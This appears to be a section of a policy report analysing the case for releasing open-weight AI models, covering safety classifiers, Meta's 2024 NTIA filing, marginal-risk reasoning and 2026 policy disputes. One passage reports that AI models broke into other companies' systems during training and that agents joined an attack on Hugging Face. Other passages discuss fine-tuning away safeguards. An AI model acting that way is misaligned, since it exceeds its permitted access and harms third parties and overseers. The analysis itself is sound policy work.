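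More recent work builds safety into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Beyond Safe Data*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that clean data is not enough because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful behavior. Its method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, aims to shape what a model does with its knowledge as well as what it knows. The researchers considered attacks by fine-tuning as well as attacks on the running model. They also built an artificial medical world with an exact definition of "safe". Their method was clearly better there than filtering or rewriting the data at stopping unsafe behavior that the model had inferred from safe material. The artificial world allowed a clean experiment, but the results are weaker evidence of how the method would fare against an attacker with a real model and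 plenty of time.

Together, these results weaken the claim that open-weight safeguards are hopeless. Data filtering in particular can make misuse harder in some areas. However, none of this protection comes from Purple Llama or similar tools. The protections that have some chance of restraining a hostile deployer are ones the original developer builds in before release.

### From gpt-oss-safeguard to Beam

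Other companies have adopted the idea of sharing safety tools. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announced two open-weight classifiers fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. A deployer writes a policy in plain language, and the classifier reads it, reasons about the message and gives a verdict. The deployer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. Spisak had asked for this kind of flexibility in 2023.

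Classifiers still have difficulty judging messages against unfamiliar rules. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger classifier scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6% on a test that gave them several policies at once, slightly ahead of GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. An answer counted only if the classifier was right about every policy, so these figures don't mean that it misjudges more than half of all messages. A deployer also can't convert them into numbers of caught and missed messages like those in the earlier example.

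Reasoning also takes more computing power and time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. gpt-oss-safeguard derives from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, which the company uses with smaller, faster classifiers that decide which content needs the slower check. A deployer could combine Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard in the same way and wrongly block far fewer people, but the second check can't catch anything the first one missed.

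Reflection, where Spisak now heads open source, put more of its effort into the model itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, reported that the company trained a separate model for safety and alignment, then combined it with the main one through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over types of harm and turns of conversation. So it failed to turn away about one harmful request in nine and to help with almost one harmless request in five. Reflection says Beam turned away at least as many harmful requests as any open-weight model on what it calls the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on every measure compared.

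Besides refusals, Reflection's testing covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, prompt injection and child safety. The company also brought in outside testers before release, including Gray Swan, which tested Beam's resistance to attack and ran a public bug bounty, and Irregular, which evaluated the model's hacking abilities. These checks were far more extensive than those Purple Llama offered in 2023. They also show that a developer can arrange outside testing before it gives up control of the weights.

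Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that when Reflection released the weights on 16 October, it also published recipes for fine-tuning Beam and tools for measuring how a customization changes its abilities and guardrails. These are the most relevant part of the release for Spisak's argument because they deal directly with the accidental damage that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found. A start-up that trains Beam to write better code can check whether the model has also become more willing to help with an attack, and fix that before customers see it.

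The tools can measure a change but not prevent it. Someone trying to remove the guardrails could use the same measurements to track their progress. Beam's licence, Apache 2.0, doesn't prohibit this because it has no list of forbidden uses.

### Tools without weights

These tools can be used with closed models as well as open ones. Llama Guard can check messages sent to a closed model as easily as those sent to Llama, and Willison described it as an openly released alternative to OpenAI's moderation service for developers. The first CyberSecEval study included OpenAI's closed GPT models. Artificial Analysis uses a version of CyberSecEval in its index, which covers both closed and open models. The index also includes a test called Iris Safety-AA, which appears to come from the Iris Safety Evaluations of Reflection, one of the index's partners.

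A company could therefore accept everything Spisak says about shared safety tools, publish all of its own, and still keep its main model closed, which would let it make sure that the filter runs. The premise about shared tools supports releasing safety tools, but it supports releasing the weights of a powerful model only when combined with the other premises.

Most open safety classifiers are adapted language models, so people can only build them if someone has published a suitable base model. Llama Guard began as Llama 2, and Prompt Guard as a public model from Microsoft. Without open weights, a hospital or a small company could not make a filter for its own needs and run it privately. This is a good reason to publish models of the size that such filters need, which so far ranges from 22 million weights, in the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, to about 120 billion. It is a weaker reason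 to publish the largest models. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a much bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, and could have done so without releasing Scout.

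## Meta's case to the US government and what followed

The case for publishing the largest models depends mostly on Spisak's remaining premise, that wide access helps defenders and spreads power while adding little marginal risk. Meta defended this premise at length in March 2024, when the US government was considering whether to limit the release of weights.

The consultation came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult outsiders and report on powerful general-purpose models whose weights are widely available. The NTIA, which ran the consultation, asked how the risks of publishing weights compare with the risks of keeping them private, what the benefits are, and what rules or voluntary measures could manage the risks and benefits. It received 332 comments.

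### Leaks, access and American leadership

Meta's claim that closed models create an "illusion of security" is mainly about leaks. Employees can steal weights, hackers can break in, and outsiders can sometimes copy a model by studying its answers. Meta cited a case from that same month, when US authorities arrested a man on charges of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta could also have cited its own first Llama model, whose weights leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

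Meta concluded that companies should not rely on secrecy alone. This is sensible, but it is a weak reason to publish weights. A leak may never happen, and a thief may keep the weights private, whereas publishing makes them available to everyone. Meta also told the NTIA that it limits access to its unreleased frontier weights to people who need it for their jobs and watches for insider threats. These precautions suggest that Meta thinks secrecy gives some protection.

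The argument about access is stronger. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Meta said that more than 800 groups had applied for grants to use Llama 2 for social benefit, and that US government agencies were building on the model. It also argued that free models guarantee some competition, since companies can't charge much for a model no better than one people can download free.

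But using a model doesn't give people a say in what its developer builds next. Meta cited estimates that training a new generation of models would soon cost more than $1 billion, which few organizations can pay. The rest can adapt the models they are given but depend on a large company for the next version. Scott (2026) makes a related complaint about both sides of the industry's dispute in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

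Meta called US restrictions on open models the most severe risk, because other countries would take the lead and their models might not reflect American values. It cited 5G, the mobile network standard, as a precedent. Unclear US rules about working with Huawei had discouraged American companies from helping to write the standard, and Huawei gained ground. The US never imposed the restrictions on open models, yet China dominated open-weight AI by July 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. American companies, including Meta, had chosen to keep many of their best models closed.

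Meta told the NTIA that the decision to open each model should depend on risks and business needs. It said it had restricted Audiobox and held back a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It also acknowledged that publishing an expensive model might make no business sense "at first, or even at all."

### How to judge marginal risk

For the risks of release, Meta adopted the method of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, the Stanford and Princeton group whose summary the NTIA also received. Their *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse:

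1. Identify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, compared with closed models and older technology.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Meta's example was phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. Criminals did this long before language models, and they can write the emails themselves or ask a closed model. Email filters already catch many of them. An open model might make the emails cheaper to produce and more persuasive, and no provider would be watching for abuse. But Meta pointed out that an email does harm only if someone acts on it. Login methods that don't rely on passwords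 work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email. The main uncertainty is how much better personalized emails will get. On this evidence the marginal risk looks small, and Meta's conclusion seems about right.

The conclusion is different for automated network intrusion, in which a model breaks into an organization's computers with little help from the person running it. In 2024, Kapoor and Bommasani's group judged that open models added little risk in a related area, the automated search for software flaws. Skilled people could already break into networks, and Meta told the NTIA that hostile states would use whatever technology they could get, open or closed. This is a fair point about states, but it is less convincing about people who want to attack a company and don't know how, because they gain the most from a model that knows how.

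Closed models can now do much of this work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

The added risk from open models then depends on how soon they catch up with closed ones. Meta told the NTIA that nobody could estimate this, though the variables it listed, such as a developer's experience, mostly affect how fast a company can build a product. At the time, Meta was comparing Llama 2 with GPT-3, a closed model three years older. The gap has since shrunk. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall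 ability. Bloomberg and other outlets inferred that China might be only months behind the American frontier, according to Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026).

Open models could lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in overall ability, since one is an imperfect guide to the other. If the lag is similar, anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's closed models within a year or so, and no developer will be able to cut off an attacker who uses it. Defenders can look for the same weaknesses first, but as Heartbleed showed, some will be slow to install the fixes. The first open model to reach that level probably carries substantial marginal risk.

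The marginal risk would be much smaller for the next model, since attackers could already use its predecessor. This is a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk. The first developer to release a model raises the baseline for everyone else, and each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already public, even as the total risk keeps growing.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

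Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that wide deployment of AI would let larger actors check the power of smaller bad ones. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, disagreed in Time that month, arguing that an attacker has to get lucky only once, while defenders have to get lucky every time. Miotti added that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to deploy.

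The usual reply is that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. This argument works fairly well for software, because a company can test its own systems before anyone else does, and fixing a flaw protects it against every later attempt to exploit that flaw. The argument works badly for Miotti's example, because nobody can patch a human body, and having the same model as the attacker does little to speed up a vaccine trial.

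Even for software, defenders don't always need published weights. A developer could give hospitals and power companies access to a closed model a few months before everyone else. Open weights help most where a closed service is unsuitable, for instance on a classified network or when a provider's filters block legitimate security work. The reply is also stronger once attackers have a capable open model from somewhere else. After Kimi K3, withholding an American model of similar ability would have denied attackers little.

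### What the NTIA decided

In its July 2024 report, the NTIA accepted marginal risk as the right measure and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but prepare to do so if the evidence changed. The agency advised the government to collect evidence about the models' risks and benefits, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if a model showed those signs, possibly by limiting access.

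Meta therefore got most of the policy it wanted, but the NTIA did not adopt the company's claim that open models are generally safer. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, partly to spread American technology abroad.

### The letter of July 2026

Four days after Kimi K3's release, Axios reported that officials were again looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. The options short of a full ban included cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Guancha reported that the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models the summer before, but that officials who feared the rules would harm innovation stopped them. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary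 Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models and threatened sanctions.

On 24 July, Meta signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signers did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI signed within about a day and Google soon after. The final list has more than 250 names, including Reflection, where Spisak works, but not Anthropic.

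Much of the letter resembles Meta's filing. The signers wrote that closed models are "not inherently safe," because they can be breached and can fail without outsiders noticing. They cited open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy, and warned that restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They also acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

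The signers gave far more space than Meta had to cost and to freedom from a single supplier, and they defended distillation as a common way to improve models. They claimed less about safety, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to it. They also left out Meta's acknowledgment that some models should stay closed, the part of its filing that matters most for a model capable of serious harm.

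Huxiu's Chinese commentary *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) criticized the comparison with software. It pointed out that people can read source code but can only test weights, so the letter's argument shifts from "transparent, therefore safe" to "testable, therefore safe." This is correct, though testing still has some value. The commentary also suggested that the leading closed developers had not signed because the letter recommends cheaper models for routine work. That explanation looked weaker after OpenAI and Google signed.

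Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, and such a government need not publish anything. But Amodei also said that it is hard to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and called for mandatory safety tests of open and closed models before release, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

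Some supporters of open models were not reassured. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to outlaw whatever makes such models useful. A testing requirement falls short of a ban, but how far short depends on what a model needs to pass. If a developer had to show that nobody could remove a model's safeguards, probably no current open model would pass. If the test instead measured what the model can do without those safeguards, many would pass.

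### Washington's exemption

On 4 August, administration officials showed AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release. It covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills and exempts American open-weight models, as Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) for the Wall Street Journal. The tests are voluntary, but executives thought it risky to skip them, and OpenAI delayed a release while officials finished the framework. Xinhua reported that an exempt model could still face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

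The exemption is defensible as long as open models trail closed ones, because tests of the leading closed models give warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But nobody can recall released weights, so the last good chance to find a danger in an open model is before publication, when the framework exempts it.

In mid-October the White House had still not published the text, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that nobody outside could be sure which models it covered. Washington has not given open models special standing either. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found them missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security. At the start of December 2026 an American company could still publish its weights, but the industry was worried enough that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was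 urging lawmakers to preserve access, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

### Muse Spark closes, then opens

Three months before it signed the letter, Meta had released its most important new model without the weights. Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs and a break with the Llama line. Outside programmers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, and Fortune (2026) observed that this made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

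Meta changed course on 10 August, releasing a small open model called Muse Glimmer and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed an answer to Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). Others saw commercial reasons. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the move as an attempt to restart a struggling AI strategy. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that wanted control of their models.

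The larger release, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wanted everyone to have access to the best models, and called open releases "part of how safety work advances across the field." Many developers can use the model for free under the licence's "limited commercial terms," which are more restrictive than Apache 2.0, the licence Meta chose for Glimmer.

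Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public. It also tested for the most severe risks under its own safety framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in the model card but had not yet released the full evaluation report when people began downloading the weights. The tools in the announcement are for running and fine-tuning the model. The announcement mentions no new safety classifier, although shared safety tools had been central to the case Meta and Spisak made in 2023.

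Meta's tests of the original Muse Spark in the spring apparently indicated high chemical and biological risk at first, and Meta then added several layers of safeguards, according to PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, an automated news summary. If that is right, the missing report matters because readers need to know whether the open version stays below the danger level after someone has trained its refusals away, a question OpenAI tried to answer for gpt-oss. A high refusal rate in the version Meta published would not answer it.

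Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that competitors could create danger by keeping their most powerful models secret.

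### What the motive explains

Meta's record fits a simple commercial explanation, that the company keeps a model closed while its lead over competitors is valuable and opens one when doing so will win developers or undercut rivals who sell access. None of this was hidden, since Spisak had said much the same about Llama in 2024 and the filing had mentioned business needs.

Still, a company can profit from a true claim. Meta has an interest in open models and Anthropic has an interest in selling a closed one, but those interests don't change how dangerous phishing emails are or how hard it is to recall released weights. The commercial policy may even be fairly cautious here, because a company that publishes only its second-best model adds less risk than one that publishes its best.

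A company's motive matters more when outsiders have to take its word for a claim. Anyone can check the argument about phishing by thinking it through, but the finding that Muse Spark Open was safe enough to release came from Meta's own tests against its own thresholds. Meta had promised to release the weights two months earlier.
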